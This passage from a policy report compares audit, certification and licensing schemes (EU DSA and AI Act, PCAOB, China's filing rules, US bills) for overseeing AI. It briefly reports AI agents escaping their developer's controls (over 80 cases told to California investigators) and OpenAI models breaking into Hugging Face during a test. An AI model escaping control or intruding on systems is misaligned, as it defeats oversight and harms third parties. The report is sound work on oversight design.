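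Three large accounting firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, carried out 17 of the first 19 audits (Albert 2025, *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*). In the first year, auditors gave 18 of the 19 services a negative overall report (Compact, *From regulation to reality*).

A service can receive an overall negative report while meeting most of its obligations, so the overall result can make compliance look worse than it is. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) found that 11 percent of opinions on individual obligations were negative in the first year and 6 percent in the second. Companies may have improved, or auditors may have become more lenient. KPMG's figures don't show which, because they cover only the opinions of auditors, and KPMG is one of those auditors.

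Auditors were toughest on precise obligations. In 43 percent of second-year reports, they gave a negative opinion on the platform's duty to promptly tell people who reported content what it had decided and how to challenge the decision.

The auditors were more lenient about "systemic risks", such as harm to public health or civic debate. The Act requires companies to assess and reduce these risks, but there is no settled benchmark for doing so. Albert found that auditors mostly checked whether a company had a documented process. For example, they advised AliExpress, Booking.com and Google Search to write clearer policies on when a new feature needs a risk assessment, but did not suggest that any particular feature should already have had one. As in the weak-plan problem in California, the company largely sets the standard that the auditor applies.

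Auditors also disagreed about what to do when the European Commission was already investigating a company. An industry group that includes the three big firms advised auditors to withhold their opinion in many such cases, because the Commission might have evidence they had not seen. In the first year, auditors therefore gave no opinion on some risk obligations for AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, which left the public with no independent view on some obligations where regulators already suspected a problem.

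X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, did not follow that advice. It gave negative opinions on how X managed systemic risks, partly because X had not properly assessed how its recommendation system affected them. X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations, citing the Commission's investigation and uncertainty about the law. X then hired BDO, a member of the industry group, and BDO gave no opinion on matters the Commission was investigating. X may have had other reasons for changing auditors, but the Act did not prevent it from replacing a critical one.

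Little evidence suggests that the audits led to official action. By January 2026, the Commission had sent 58 requests for information and opened 15 investigations, according to KPMG. Three had ended, two with binding commitments and one with a fine. KPMG links the investigations to companies' answers to the requests, not to the audits. The fine, €120 million against X in December 2025 for breaking transparency rules, came from an investigation that began in 2023, before the first audit reports appeared. Some companies may still have fixed problems because an auditor found them, and those fixes would not appear in enforcement figures.

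### A public board that inspects auditors

The United States still lets companies pay their financial auditors, but it created a public body to inspect those auditors after Enron, an energy company that had hidden large debts, collapsed in 2001. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned about $25 million from auditing the company in 2000 and another $27 million from other services, and it could have lost both sources of income by reporting honestly.

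Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. A listed company still chooses and pays its auditor, but a committee of its independent directors, rather than its executives, makes the choice. Auditors may not sell certain other services, such as bookkeeping, to the companies they audit. Three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, wanted to force companies to change auditors regularly, but Congress did not adopt the idea.

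The Act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit corporation that the SEC supervises. The board has four main powers:

- It registers audit firms, and an unregistered firm may not audit a listed company.
- It writes auditing standards, subject to SEC approval.
- It inspects firms with at least 100 listed clients every year and others with listed clients at least every three years, and publishes reports on the results.
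- It can fine auditors or bar them from the work. Penalties in its 2025 auditing cases came to $17.6 million, half the 2024 total, according to JD Supra's *Executive Summary of Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) Enforcement Activity*.

The PCAOB's 2026 budget is $362 million, most of it from a $306 million fee on public companies and brokers, CFO Dive reports. A company therefore helps pay for inspections but cannot withhold the money if it dislikes the findings. The board has approved a $350 million budget for 2027, which the SEC must still clear (Umesh, 2026, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*). The board said in a statement on the 2026 budget that it has more than 500 inspectors, who examine 220 to 230 audit firms a year.

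The table shows how often inspectors found that an auditor had approved a company's accounts or financial controls without enough evidence. The figures come from Ho and Flook (2026), *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*. The Big Four are Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC.

| Audit firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big Four combined | 26% | 20% | 8% |
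| EY alone | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

Inspectors mostly choose audits that look risky, so these rates are probably higher than those for all audits. A deficient audit also does not mean the company's accounts were wrong. But more than twenty years after Enron, inspectors were still finding serious faults in about a quarter of the Big Four audits they examined, so public inspection has revealed poor work without eliminating it.

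The sharp improvement in 2025 may not be entirely real. George Kramer, a lawyer at the board for 12 years, argues in *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) that the earlier trend would have led to a rate of 14 to 17 percent, not 8. The SEC under President Trump has replaced all but one of the board's members and cut its budget and staff. Its new chair is a retired EY auditor. In June 2026 the board proposed dropping a rule that would make the largest firms hire an outside expert to evaluate their quality control, according to Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*.

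EY instead credits a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. Kramer accepts that any explanation is speculative, because the law keeps most of the inspection process secret. But if he is right, a public inspector can become lenient too, even though the companies it inspects do not choose it.

### Which features have evidence behind them?

Only the Gujarat study compared similar companies under different audit rules, so its package of changes has much stronger support than anything else here.

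| Feature | Evidence | How strong is it? |
|---|---|---|
| Someone other than the company assigns the auditor | Part of the Gujarat package | Strong for the package, unknown alone |
| A central fund pays a fee that covers the work | Part of the Gujarat package | Strong for the package, unknown alone |
| Someone repeats a sample of the auditor's work | Part of the Gujarat package | Strong for the package, tentative alone |
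| Auditors earn more for accuracy | Reported pollution in Gujarat jumped when this began | Strong for the package, moderate alone |
| The regulator punishes serious violations | Gujarat's dirtiest plants cut pollution most | Suggestive |
| The law is clear about who needs an audit | Few New York employers posted one | Suggestive |
| A public board inspects auditors | US inspectors find many poor audits, and rates have fallen | Plausible, with no comparison group |
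| Auditors may not sell the client other services | Enron's payments to Arthur Andersen | Plausible, based mainly on one scandal |
| Companies must change auditors regularly | Gujarat's old system had this rule and still failed | Not enough alone |

A government could copy the four Gujarat changes for AI fairly cheaply. If eight developers each paid $1 million into a fund, the fund would cover eight audits at about the second of the four AI Assurance Levels proposed by Brundage and colleagues. Having another team repeat a fifth of the work might add $1.6 million. Illinois has none of the four changes. Under California's proposed ASSURE Act, the state would assign auditors, and under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Department could order a repeat assessment.

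### Where the comparison with frontier AI is weak

Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, so the board could ban a dishonest one without stopping the audits. Frontier AI may have only a few capable auditors, and some may have worked for several developers. Random assignment could also give a developer an auditor who lacks the right expertise, for instance in biological weapons.

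Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year when they need time to learn about a client, which would make sense for AI. They also think auditors in a concentrated market may have stronger reputations to protect, but note that this has not kept financial reporting reliable in the United States.

Repeat checks are also harder for AI. In Gujarat, an engineer could return to the same chimney ten days later, measure the same pollutant and compare the result with a legal limit. A second AI auditor could check whether a developer ran a promised test. But two competent experts may disagree about whether the developer's safeguards are good enough, so paying auditors to agree with a second opinion could encourage them to give the conventional answer instead of reporting an unusual danger.

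The biggest difference is that catastrophes are rare. Suppose an auditor estimates a 1 in 1,000 chance each year that a model will cause a disaster, but the true chance is 1 in 100. The chance of no disaster in ten years is still about 90 percent, so the auditor will probably appear to have been right. With only a few developers, no experiment could measure whether better audits prevent such disasters.

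Regulators would have to judge AI auditors by more frequent events, such as agents escaping their developer's controls. OpenAI told California investigators about more than 80 such cases. If an auditor had reported that the company's controls worked well during that period, a public inspector could ask which cases the auditor knew about and what evidence supported its conclusion.

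## What would certification of AI systems require?

A company can already get an accredited certificate for the way it manages AI. There is no comparable certificate for the safety of a frontier model, and still no agreed standard for assessing it. The EU has gone furthest towards compulsory checks, which will cover AI used in sensitive work such as hiring and identifying people. Those rules start in December 2027 and will let many companies assess their own products.

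### The chain behind a certificate

Certification starts with a testable standard. "The tool must treat applicants fairly" is too vague to test. A standard for a hiring tool might instead require it to shortlist women at no less than 80 percent of the rate for men, with a test method that specifies which applications to use. Suppose the certifier feeds the tool 5,000 applications from men and 5,000 from equally qualified women. If it shortlists 1,000 men and 900 women, the ratio is 90 percent and the tool passes. The tool could still discriminate against disabled applicants, because this standard doesn't cover them.

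| Link in the chain | In the hiring example | Does it need legislation? |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | The 80 percent rule | Not to write it, but to make it compulsory |
| Method | The 10,000 test applications | Only if the certifier needs data that the company won't share |
| Certifier | Runs the test and decides | Only if the law reserves the work for approved bodies |
| Accreditor | Checks that the certifier is competent and independent | Not for a voluntary scheme |
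| Later checks | Retests the tool that customers are using | A contract can allow them, but a law can guarantee them |
| Withdrawal | The certifier cancels the certificate | A contract is enough to cancel it, but only a law can stop sales |

A purely private scheme can therefore have every link, but a company that loses its certificate can continue to sell the product.

EU law adds a step between accreditor and certifier. Each member state has a single national accreditation body, which acts as a public authority. A certifier that wants to do the outside assessments the AI Act requires must also become a "notified body". According to *Notification*, a page from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, a notified body is one that a national authority has verified, designated and reported to the Commission and the other member states.

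### A certified company or a certified product

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organization manages AI. A company that follows it decides who is responsible for its AI, assesses risks, sets procedures and reviews whether they work. A second standard, ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, sets extra requirements for the bodies that certify companies to ISO/IEC 42001 (ISO, 2025). It builds on ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for certifiers of management systems, and covers the certification of organizations that "provide, develop or use AI systems" (IEC, 2025).

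Product certifiers normally work to a different standard, ISO/IEC 17065. Europe's association of accreditors recommends it for the AI Act's outside assessment because the assessor has to examine the product's technical documentation as well as the company's management.

| What the certifier examined | What a buyer may infer | What a buyer may not infer |
|---|---|---|
| How the company manages AI | It has procedures for AI risks, and the auditor found that it generally follows them | Any particular product is accurate, fair or safe |
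| One product for a stated use | The version examined met the standard | It suits other uses, or later versions are as good |
| A model's behaviour | It stayed within set limits in the tests | It has no dangerous abilities that the tests missed |

Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had received accredited ISO/IEC 42001 certification. A bank that buys access to Claude can take the certification as evidence that the company manages AI risks in an orderly way, but not that Claude will refuse to help a hacker. The bank should also check the certificate's scope, since a company can have only some of its activities certified.

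### A hiring tool and a face-recognition system in the EU

The AI Act's "high-risk" category covers AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, and AI for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III. In *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (2026), Jacobs, Kuch and two colleagues at Germany's accreditation body mapped which kind of assessment applies to which system.

Suppose a software company sells a tool that ranks job applicants. Employment is on the Annex III list, so the tool is high-risk, but the company assesses it without any outside body. It checks its own quality management and compares its technical documentation with the Act's requirements, such as those on data quality, human oversight and accuracy. Then it signs a declaration of conformity and adds the CE mark, the EU's label for products that meet its rules. An employer who sees the mark can infer that the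 company has taken legal responsibility for the claim that the tool complies, but not that anyone else has tested it.

A vendor might argue that its tool is not high-risk, for example because it only sorts applications by date. New York employers could make a similar judgment about their software without telling anyone. In the EU, the vendor must write down its reasoning before selling the tool, and register the tool in an EU database. Officials can ask to see the reasoning. Tools that profile people, as ranking tools usually do, do not qualify for this exemption.

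Suppose another company sells a camera system that compares the faces in a crowd with a database. This is remote biometric identification, and the Act treats it more strictly. The company may assess the system itself only if it has fully applied harmonised standards (European standards that the EU has recognized for this purpose) or the Commission's common specifications. If these don't exist, or the company has applied only some of them, a notified body must examine the company's quality management and the system's technical documentation. The notified body can demand further tests and, as a last resort, access to the trained model.

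| | Hiring tool | Remote biometric system |
|---|---|---|
| Who assesses it if the standards are fully applied? | The provider | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses |
| Who assesses it if they are missing or only partly applied? | The provider | A notified body |
| Who assesses it if it is for police or immigration officials? | The provider | A public market surveillance authority, if it needs an outside assessment |
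| When do the duties begin? | December 2, 2027 | December 2, 2027 |

Article 43 normally lets the provider choose any notified body, according to SpringLex (2024), an unofficial copy of the Act. This creates the same conflict of interest as in Gujarat's old audit system. The European Union's 2026 amendments changed the arrangement for some systems that the AI Office supervises, including many that a developer builds on its own general-purpose model. When such a system needs outside assessment, the Commission is responsible for the assessment and entrusts it to a notified body acting on the Commission's behalf. The Commission can take the work away immediately if the body does it badly. The provider still pays the body directly but no longer seems to choose it.

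General-purpose models themselves need no certificate, because the EU relies on the AI Office to supervise their providers.

### AI inside other products

AI in a regulated product goes through that product's usual assessment, with the AI Act's requirements added. This avoids two separate inspections of, say, a scanner that uses AI to detect tumours. But AI that serves as a safety component counts as high-risk only if the product law already requires an outside assessment. Jacobs and colleagues object that AI can make a product more dangerous than lawmakers assumed when they wrote the product law. Most custom-made medical devices, for example, need no outside assessment even when a similar mass-produced device would, so AI inside them can fall outside the high-risk rules.

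They also found that many of the product procedures involve no audit of the company's quality management. The final amendments, adopted later, largely resolve this second objection by requiring an assessment of quality management for high-risk AI in these products, but they do not resolve the first.

### The standards and the assessors are late

The high-risk rules were due to start in August 2026, but Annex III systems now have until December 2, 2027, and AI in regulated products until August 2, 2028. Diplo's *The gap between AI rules and AI reality* attributes the delay to the institutions that were supposed to prepare for the law. The two European bodies writing the technical standards missed their 2025 deadline. Many governments were late in naming enforcement authorities, and the Commission was late with its guidance on which systems count as high-risk.

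The new dates are fixed, so the duties will begin even if the standards are late again. If they are, the hiring company could still assess its own tool, but it would have to interpret the Act's general wording without an agreed method. The camera company would lose the option of assessing itself and would have to find a notified body.

A provider that needs a notified body may have trouble finding one. In March 2026, DEKRA (2026), a German testing company, announced that it was the first body accredited for biometric AI under the Act. Accreditation shows that DEKRA is competent, but the company also needs notification before it can do the assessments. It is unclear how many bodies have completed both steps. The European Commission's *Article 35* requires the Commission to publish a list of notified bodies, so a buyer can check whether the issuer of a certificate is on it.

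Each body is also approved only for certain kinds of AI. The amendments list separate codes for remote biometric identification, for sorting people into categories by their biometric data, and for recognizing emotions. Other codes cover the underlying technology, such as generative AI or AI agents. The codes should stop a firm from certifying kinds of AI it doesn't understand, but they also divide a small supply of assessors into smaller groups.

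Medical technology has a similar shortage. In October 2025, the association of notified bodies for medical devices warned that a lack of organizations able to review AI devices could "massively hinder" the Act (Taylor, 2025, *Euro Roundup*). The amendments temporarily let existing product assessors examine high-risk AI if officials have already checked certain aspects of their competence and independence. These assessors must apply for designation under the AI Act by January 28, 2028, about six months before the rules for their products start.

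### Britain decided to certify people first

The UK has no law that requires AI certificates, so its government started with the people who check AI systems. Its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) covers "AI assurance", a broad term for measuring and communicating whether an AI system is trustworthy. More than 520 companies worked in this market in 2024, but customers could not easily tell which were good. Some organizations offered certificates in AI assurance, but none of them was accredited by UKAS, the national accreditor.

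Officials compared three ways to raise quality:

- Professional certification or registration would show that an individual has the right skills.
- Process certification would approve a particular method, such as a way of testing for bias.
- Accreditation would show that a whole firm is competent and impartial.

They put professional certification first because the other two depend more heavily on technical standards, which are still developing. If officials certified one method of bias testing now, they might wrongly suggest that experts agree on it. Firms would also find it harder to improve a method once it was certified. Certification can also be slow and expensive. Cybersecurity products took an average of six months to a year to certify under an international scheme called the Common Criteria.

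Under the plan, a consortium is to write a voluntary code of ethics in its first year. It will also help work out which skills assurers need and what information they need from clients. Only then would it develop a certification or registration scheme for people, possibly starting with AI auditors. Accreditation of firms and certification of methods could follow as the standards mature. The plan does not cover certifying AI products.

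By June 2026, BCS, the professional institute for IT, was leading work on the new profession, and the trade association techUK was leading an industry advisory group, according to techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step*. UKAS has also started on one part of the later stage, developing accreditation for bodies that certify companies to ISO/IEC 42001.

Starting with skills makes sense when nobody has settled what an AI assurer should know. But skilled people can still write bad reports, as Gujarat's auditors did. British assurers also complain that clients withhold information. The roadmap proposes guidelines on what clients should share, but even a highly qualified assurer would still have no legal right to see a model.

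### What a certifier missed at a breast implant factory

Hundreds of thousands of women received breast implants made by Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company. PIP had approval to use a medical-grade silicone gel but filled many of the implants with a cheaper industrial one. TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, had certified PIP's quality system and reviewed the implants' design on paper.

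TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with advance notice, according to the EU Court of Justice's 2017 judgment in *Schmitt v. TÜV Rheinland*. It never inspected PIP's business records or had the implants examined. Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who had her implants removed, argued that delivery notes and invoices would have revealed that PIP was not using the approved gel. French government inspectors discovered the fraud in 2010, and France then took the implants off the market.

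The court ruled that a notified body had no general duty to make surprise visits, examine devices or inspect business records. It had to investigate further only when it had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements. The law at the time already allowed surprise visits, so TÜV Rheinland could have made them but did not have to. The ruling did not clear TÜV Rheinland of all liability, and a Paris appeal court found it negligent in 2021.

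The EU turned some of these powers into duties. Under the Medical Devices Regulation of 2017, which took effect in 2021, notified bodies must visit manufacturers of higher-risk devices without warning at least once every five years. During these visits they must normally test a sample of the devices or take one from the production line. They must also carry out an ordinary audit at least once a year.

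The AI Act is closer to the old medical rules in this respect. A notified body must audit the provider periodically and may run further tests on the system during an audit, but the Act does not require surprise visits or a sample test. An AI company could commit PIP's kind of fraud by giving the assessor a carefully tuned model and selling its customers a cheaper one. An assessor could detect this by buying access as an ordinary customer and repeating some of the tests. That would cost little compared with a factory inspection, so the law could reasonably require it.

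### When the model changes

AI companies also change their products for legitimate reasons, and much more often than implant makers do. A certificate for a company's management can stay valid through these changes because it doesn't depend on one model. The certifier normally returns every year and can check whether the company followed its own procedure for updates. A product certificate covers a particular product, so someone has to decide when changes have made it a different one.

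In the EU, a "substantial modification" triggers a new assessment. This is a change that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment and that either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. For the hiring tool, the rule might work like this:

| Change | New assessment? |
|---|---|
| The company redesigns the menus | No |
| It retrains the tool every month, within limits it documented in the first assessment | Probably not |
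| It replaces the underlying language model, and the tool now shortlists 780 women for every 1,000 men | Probably yes |
| It sells the tool to universities for ranking applicants | Yes, because the purpose has changed |

In the third case, the ratio has fallen from 90 to 78 percent, so the tool would fail the invented standard. But the company will discover this only if it repeats the test. Because it assesses its own tool, it also decides whether the change was substantial. A company with a certificate from a notified body must tell that body about any planned change that could affect compliance, and the body decides whether a new assessment is needed. Even if nothing changes, a certificate for an Annex III system expires after at most four years.

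The hiring company may not control the update. If its tool runs on another developer's language model, that developer could suddenly replace the model. The Act requires the two companies to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the hiring company needs to comply. A sensible agreement would include advance notice of updates and continued access to the old version during retesting.

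Companies also need to know in advance what counts as a substantial change. The Commission planned to issue guidelines on this, according to a document in IPEX, a database shared by the EU's parliaments. A very strict definition could make products less safe, because a company might postpone fixing a security flaw if every new version needed a six-month assessment.

The EU's transition rules create a similar problem. If the hiring tool is on sale before December 2, 2027, the company only has to assess it after significantly changing the design. This gives the company a reason to launch early and then avoid major improvements. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if their design stays the same.

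Basing the trigger on test results instead of the size of the change could reduce these problems. The hiring company could rerun the same 10,000 applications after every update and call in an assessor only if the ratio fell by more than a few points. Most updates would then need no outside review. This would work less well for a frontier model, because an update might add a dangerous ability that none of the existing tests measure.

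## What would a license to develop or release an AI model require?

Licensing AI models would require a law that makes it illegal to develop or release them without permission, and an authority able to decide who gets permission. A company that loses its license has to stop the licensed activity, which losing a certificate doesn't require. No US law requires a license for a frontier model. China comes closest, because companies there must register generative AI services before offering them to the public, though its tests mostly cover political and other sensitive content.

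### What a licensing law must contain

A license can approve a person, a company or a product. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) found that most AI licensing proposals would require permission to release a particular model, much as a vaccine needs approval before sale. A 2023 bill by Senators Elizabeth Warren and Lindsey Graham would instead have licensed the largest platforms as companies. Officials have fewer decisions to make when they license companies, but a well-run company can still build a dangerous model.

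The table uses an invented law on releasing models to show the parts it would need.

| Part of the law | Example | What could go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Ban | Nobody may release a covered model without a license | Companies can ignore the scheme |
| Trigger | The law covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations | Developers can't tell whether they need a license |
| Standard of proof | The developer must show that the model gives amateurs no substantial help in making a biological weapon | Officials have to judge whether a model is "safe" in general |
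| Deadline | The agency decides within 60 days | A delay works as a ban |
| Conditions | The developer protects the weights, monitors misuse and reports incidents | The developer can drop its safeguards after approval |
| Inspection | Officials can test the model that customers use | The developer can submit one model and sell another |
| Suspension | The agency can halt access in an emergency | Harm continues while lawyers argue |
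| Appeal | A court can quickly review a refusal or suspension | One official's mistake can ruin a company |

The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is poor. If California accuses a developer of breaking its own safety framework, the state has to prove it, whereas a license applicant has to prove its own case. If nobody could tell whether a new model would help an amateur make a virus, the developer could probably release it in California, but under the hypothetical licensing law it would have to keep testing.

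The law also has to specify what happens if the agency misses its deadline. Automatic approval could let a dangerous model through when officials had too much work, while automatic refusal would let them block a company by doing nothing. Allowing the agency one extension, if it gives written reasons, might be a reasonable compromise.

Guha and colleagues doubt that regulators can write good standards for general-purpose models. A crash test imitates common road accidents, but a model that can do thousands of tasks has no typical use for a test to imitate. A license could avoid part of this problem by covering only a few catastrophic dangers. A health regulator, for example, would then have to examine separately whether the model gives good medical advice.

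### Permission to train, to use internally or to release

The government could require permission at three points, and officials would know more at each one.

| Permission to | Evidence available | What officials still wouldn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Train | The developer's security, its plans, and tests of its earlier models | What the new model will be able to do |
| Use internally | Early tests of the new model and its safeguards | How it behaves over months of real work |
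| Release | Full test results and records of internal use | What millions of users will try, or how people will modify downloaded weights |

*Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), an early licensing proposal, argues that requiring a license only for release may not be enough. Someone could steal or leak the model first, and developers often let staff and paid testers use a model before its official release. The proposal suggests permitting training only if the developer has protections against theft and has assessed the risks before training starts. Officials can check both without knowing what the model will be able to do.

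Developers can use a model internally long before they release it. Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities, for at least six weeks before the company announced it, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026). A release license would not have applied during those weeks. It might not have prevented the Hugging Face intrusion either, because OpenAI's models broke in during a test.

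But a license for internal use would be hard to run. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that a company can change an internal model continuously, because no customers expect stable versions, and that outsiders see few signs of what the company is doing. A license for one version might be out of date within days. Regular reports may be more practical. Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, recommend disclosing a model's capabilities, internal uses, safeguards and governance. Officials could then investigate the most worrying cases instead of approving every version.

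A licensing law would have to mention internal use explicitly. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) calls it an open question whether the EU's AI Act applies to a model that only its developer uses.

US nuclear regulators have separate requirements for building a reactor and for operating it, as *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) notes in its study of how US courts might treat AI licensing. An AI law could similarly require good security before training and evidence about the model itself before release.

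### Which models should need a license?

Most proposals would require a license when training a model uses more than a set amount of computation, but a fixed threshold will miss more dangerous models as training methods improve. Suppose a model with dangerous hacking abilities takes 10^26 operations to train today, and better methods cut the computation needed to a third of the previous year's level each year. After two years, training an equally dangerous model would take about 1.1 × 10^25 operations, well below the usual American threshold. After three years, it would take about 3.7 × 10^24, which is also below the EU's threshold.

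Without waiting for better methods, a developer can train a small model on the answers of a larger one, a technique called distillation, or adapt a model that someone else has trained. Adapting a model typically takes less than 1 percent of the computing power used to train the original, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026).

A developer can also use more computing power when the model runs, for example by letting it work on a problem for longer. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that none of the existing thresholds it reviewed counts this extra computing power. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that it could make a model below the threshold as powerful as models above it, though many of the techniques stop helping after a point.

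The threshold can also cover harmless models. If the price of computing power halves every two years, a training run that costs $100 million today will cost $25 million in four years. A translation company might then train a model with more than 10^26 operations and need a license, even if the model was far behind the frontier and useless to a terrorist.

| Trigger | When a developer knows whether it applies | What it can miss | What it can wrongly include |
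|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Before training | Efficient, distilled or adapted models | Large but harmless models |
| Company size | Before training | A small company, or a rich laboratory with no sales | Harmless models from large companies |
| Results of capability tests | After training | Abilities that the tests don't reveal | Models with abilities that good safeguards would control |

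Capability tests come closest to measuring the dangers the law is meant to address, but they come too late to decide who needs permission to train a model. Someone also has to choose which models to test. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) therefore suggests using computing power as an initial filter for closer evaluation. Under such a law, a developer above the threshold would notify the agency, and only models that reached a danger level in the tests would need a license to be released. The agency could also order tests of a model below the threshold if there was evidence that the model was dangerous.

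Officials would need to adjust the computing-power threshold often. If a change took 18 months and the computing power needed for a given capability fell to a third each year, the old threshold would be about five times too high by the time the new one took effect.

### China's registration scheme

China has run a permission scheme for public generative AI services since August 2023. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, issued the rules with six other government departments. They apply to services that could influence public opinion or mobilize people, which officials interpret broadly enough to include ordinary chatbots. The rules call the procedure a "filing", but a company has to complete it before opening such a service to the public. In practice it works like this:

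1. The company tests its service and writes a security assessment.
2. It applies to the CAC's provincial office, with details of its training data, a list of blocked keywords and its test questions.
3. Provincial officials review the application, test the service and pass the case to the national CAC.
4. The national CAC carries out its own review. If it is satisfied, it gives the service a filing number and adds it to a public list.

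An app that only uses an approved model can go through a lighter local registration. By the end of 2024, 302 services had completed the full procedure, 238 of them that year.

The 2023 rules let officials warn a company, criticize it publicly, order it to correct a problem, and suspend the service if it refuses or the case is serious. Fines under related rules on algorithms are only 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (roughly $1,400 to $14,000), so suspension is the greater threat. Local regulators have acted against AI services that had not filed, according to the University of Turku analysis.

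The tests mainly cover content. Technical requirements published in 2024 listed 31 risks, including threats to "core socialist values", discrimination, and violations of privacy or intellectual property. A company had to prepare at least 2,000 test questions. The model had to give acceptable answers to at least 90 percent of a sample of 1,000 questions, and refuse at least 95 percent of a sample of questions it was not supposed to answer. Companies were also told to pay attention to AI that could deceive people, copy itself or help make weapons, but the requirements included no test for these dangers.

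In April 2026, ten Chinese departments issued a trial guideline that goes further than earlier rules. It links ethics reviews to algorithm filing and requires government departments to organize expert reviews of high-risk activities, including AI that makes its own decisions where safety is critical. These reviews might bring more safety expertise into the system, but they also cover AI that can influence public opinion.

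The 2023 rules apply only to models offered to the Chinese public, so a company could train a dangerous model and use it internally without this permission.

China has shown that a government can process hundreds of applications when the test is specific and easy to repeat. Officials can count how often a chatbot refuses forbidden questions, but they can't use a similar count to find out whether it could guide an amateur through months of laboratory work. The scheme also illustrates a danger of licensing, since a government that can approve AI services can use this power to control what people read.

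### Two US proposals

In the United States, two bills would give the federal government a say in whether companies may release advanced AI. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, from Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, would set up a testing program in the Department of Energy. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would go much further. Both bills will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress enacts them first.

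| | Hawley-Blumenthal | Sanders-Casar |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | More than 10^26 operations | 10^25 operations for the pause on development; abilities for the permanent ban |
| What it would prohibit | Releasing a covered model without taking part in federal testing | Superintelligence, systems with listed warning signs, and advanced development during the pause |
| Does the ban cover internal use? | No, though developers must still take part in testing | Yes |
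| Standard for release | None | Approval from a new Department of Artificial Intelligence |
| Penalty | At least $1 million a day | Up to 20 years in prison, and a "corporate death penalty" for companies |
| Duration | Seven years, unless Congress renews the program | The ban is permanent; the pause ends when the department has staff and rules |

The Hawley-Blumenthal bill comes close to licensing but sets no standard that a model must meet. A developer must join the program and hand over whatever the Secretary of Energy requests, which can include its code, training data and model weights. The program tests the model and gives the developer a report. Even if the tests showed that the model could help terrorists, a developer that had cooperated fully could still release it. The bill also sets no deadline for the tests or procedure for appeals. If officials decided that "participating" meant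 waiting for the report, slow testing could delay a release indefinitely.

Under the bill, the program would serve partly as research for a later law. Within 360 days, the Secretary would have to recommend a permanent system to Congress, including any licensing requirements. The Secretary could also propose a new definition of the models covered, but it would take effect only if Congress passed a resolution approving it. A draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn includes a similar program and ban, according to a summary from her office.

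The Sanders-Casar bill defines superintelligence as a system that beats humans at most mental tasks or could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports that after the pause, any company that built or sold advanced AI would need a charter from the new department. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that developers would also have to submit plans before development and get final approval before public release.

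A separate ban on "precursor" traits might affect companies sooner. The traits include being able to deceive humans, hack into computers, "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research, or help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of them, as Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) explains. The sponsors said in their press release that today's models can automate research and get around restrictions to hack computers, so the ban would apparently cover models already in use.

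This might be what the sponsors want, since they think the danger is already serious. But a ban on "possessing" such a system could also make a safety researcher a criminal for downloading one to study it. Sanders and Casar's one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, assigns the new department to supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities. That suggests a way to make existing models comply, but nobody yet knows how to remove every such capability reliably.

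A president who opposed AI development could prolong the pause by leaving the department's posts empty, and one who favoured development could approve weak rules quickly. In November, Casar suggested a narrower bill against recursive self-improvement for the next Congress, hoping that some Republicans would support it.

### What a president could not do, and what courts might object to

A president cannot require a license by executive order, because an order can direct agencies to use their existing powers but cannot make it illegal for a private company to release a model. The Supreme Court applied a similar limit in 1952, when it ruled that President Truman needed authority from Congress or the Constitution to order the government to take over steel mills during the Korean War. Executive Order 14409 expressly disclaims any authority for mandatory licensing.

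An agency could not easily use an old statute to require licenses. Under the "major questions" doctrine, courts expect Congress to clearly authorize an agency to decide matters of great economic or political importance. Mark and Scher conclude that Congress would have to pass a new law. Since 2024, courts have also stopped deferring to agencies' interpretations of unclear statutes. Congress would therefore be wise to specify whether the license covers training and internal use, and to explicitly allow the agency to change the threshold.

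Mark and Scher worry that ordinary rulemaking would be too slow for AI, even under a good statute. They also advise lawmakers to define when a developer becomes entitled to a license, because that affects what kind of hearing the developer must receive.

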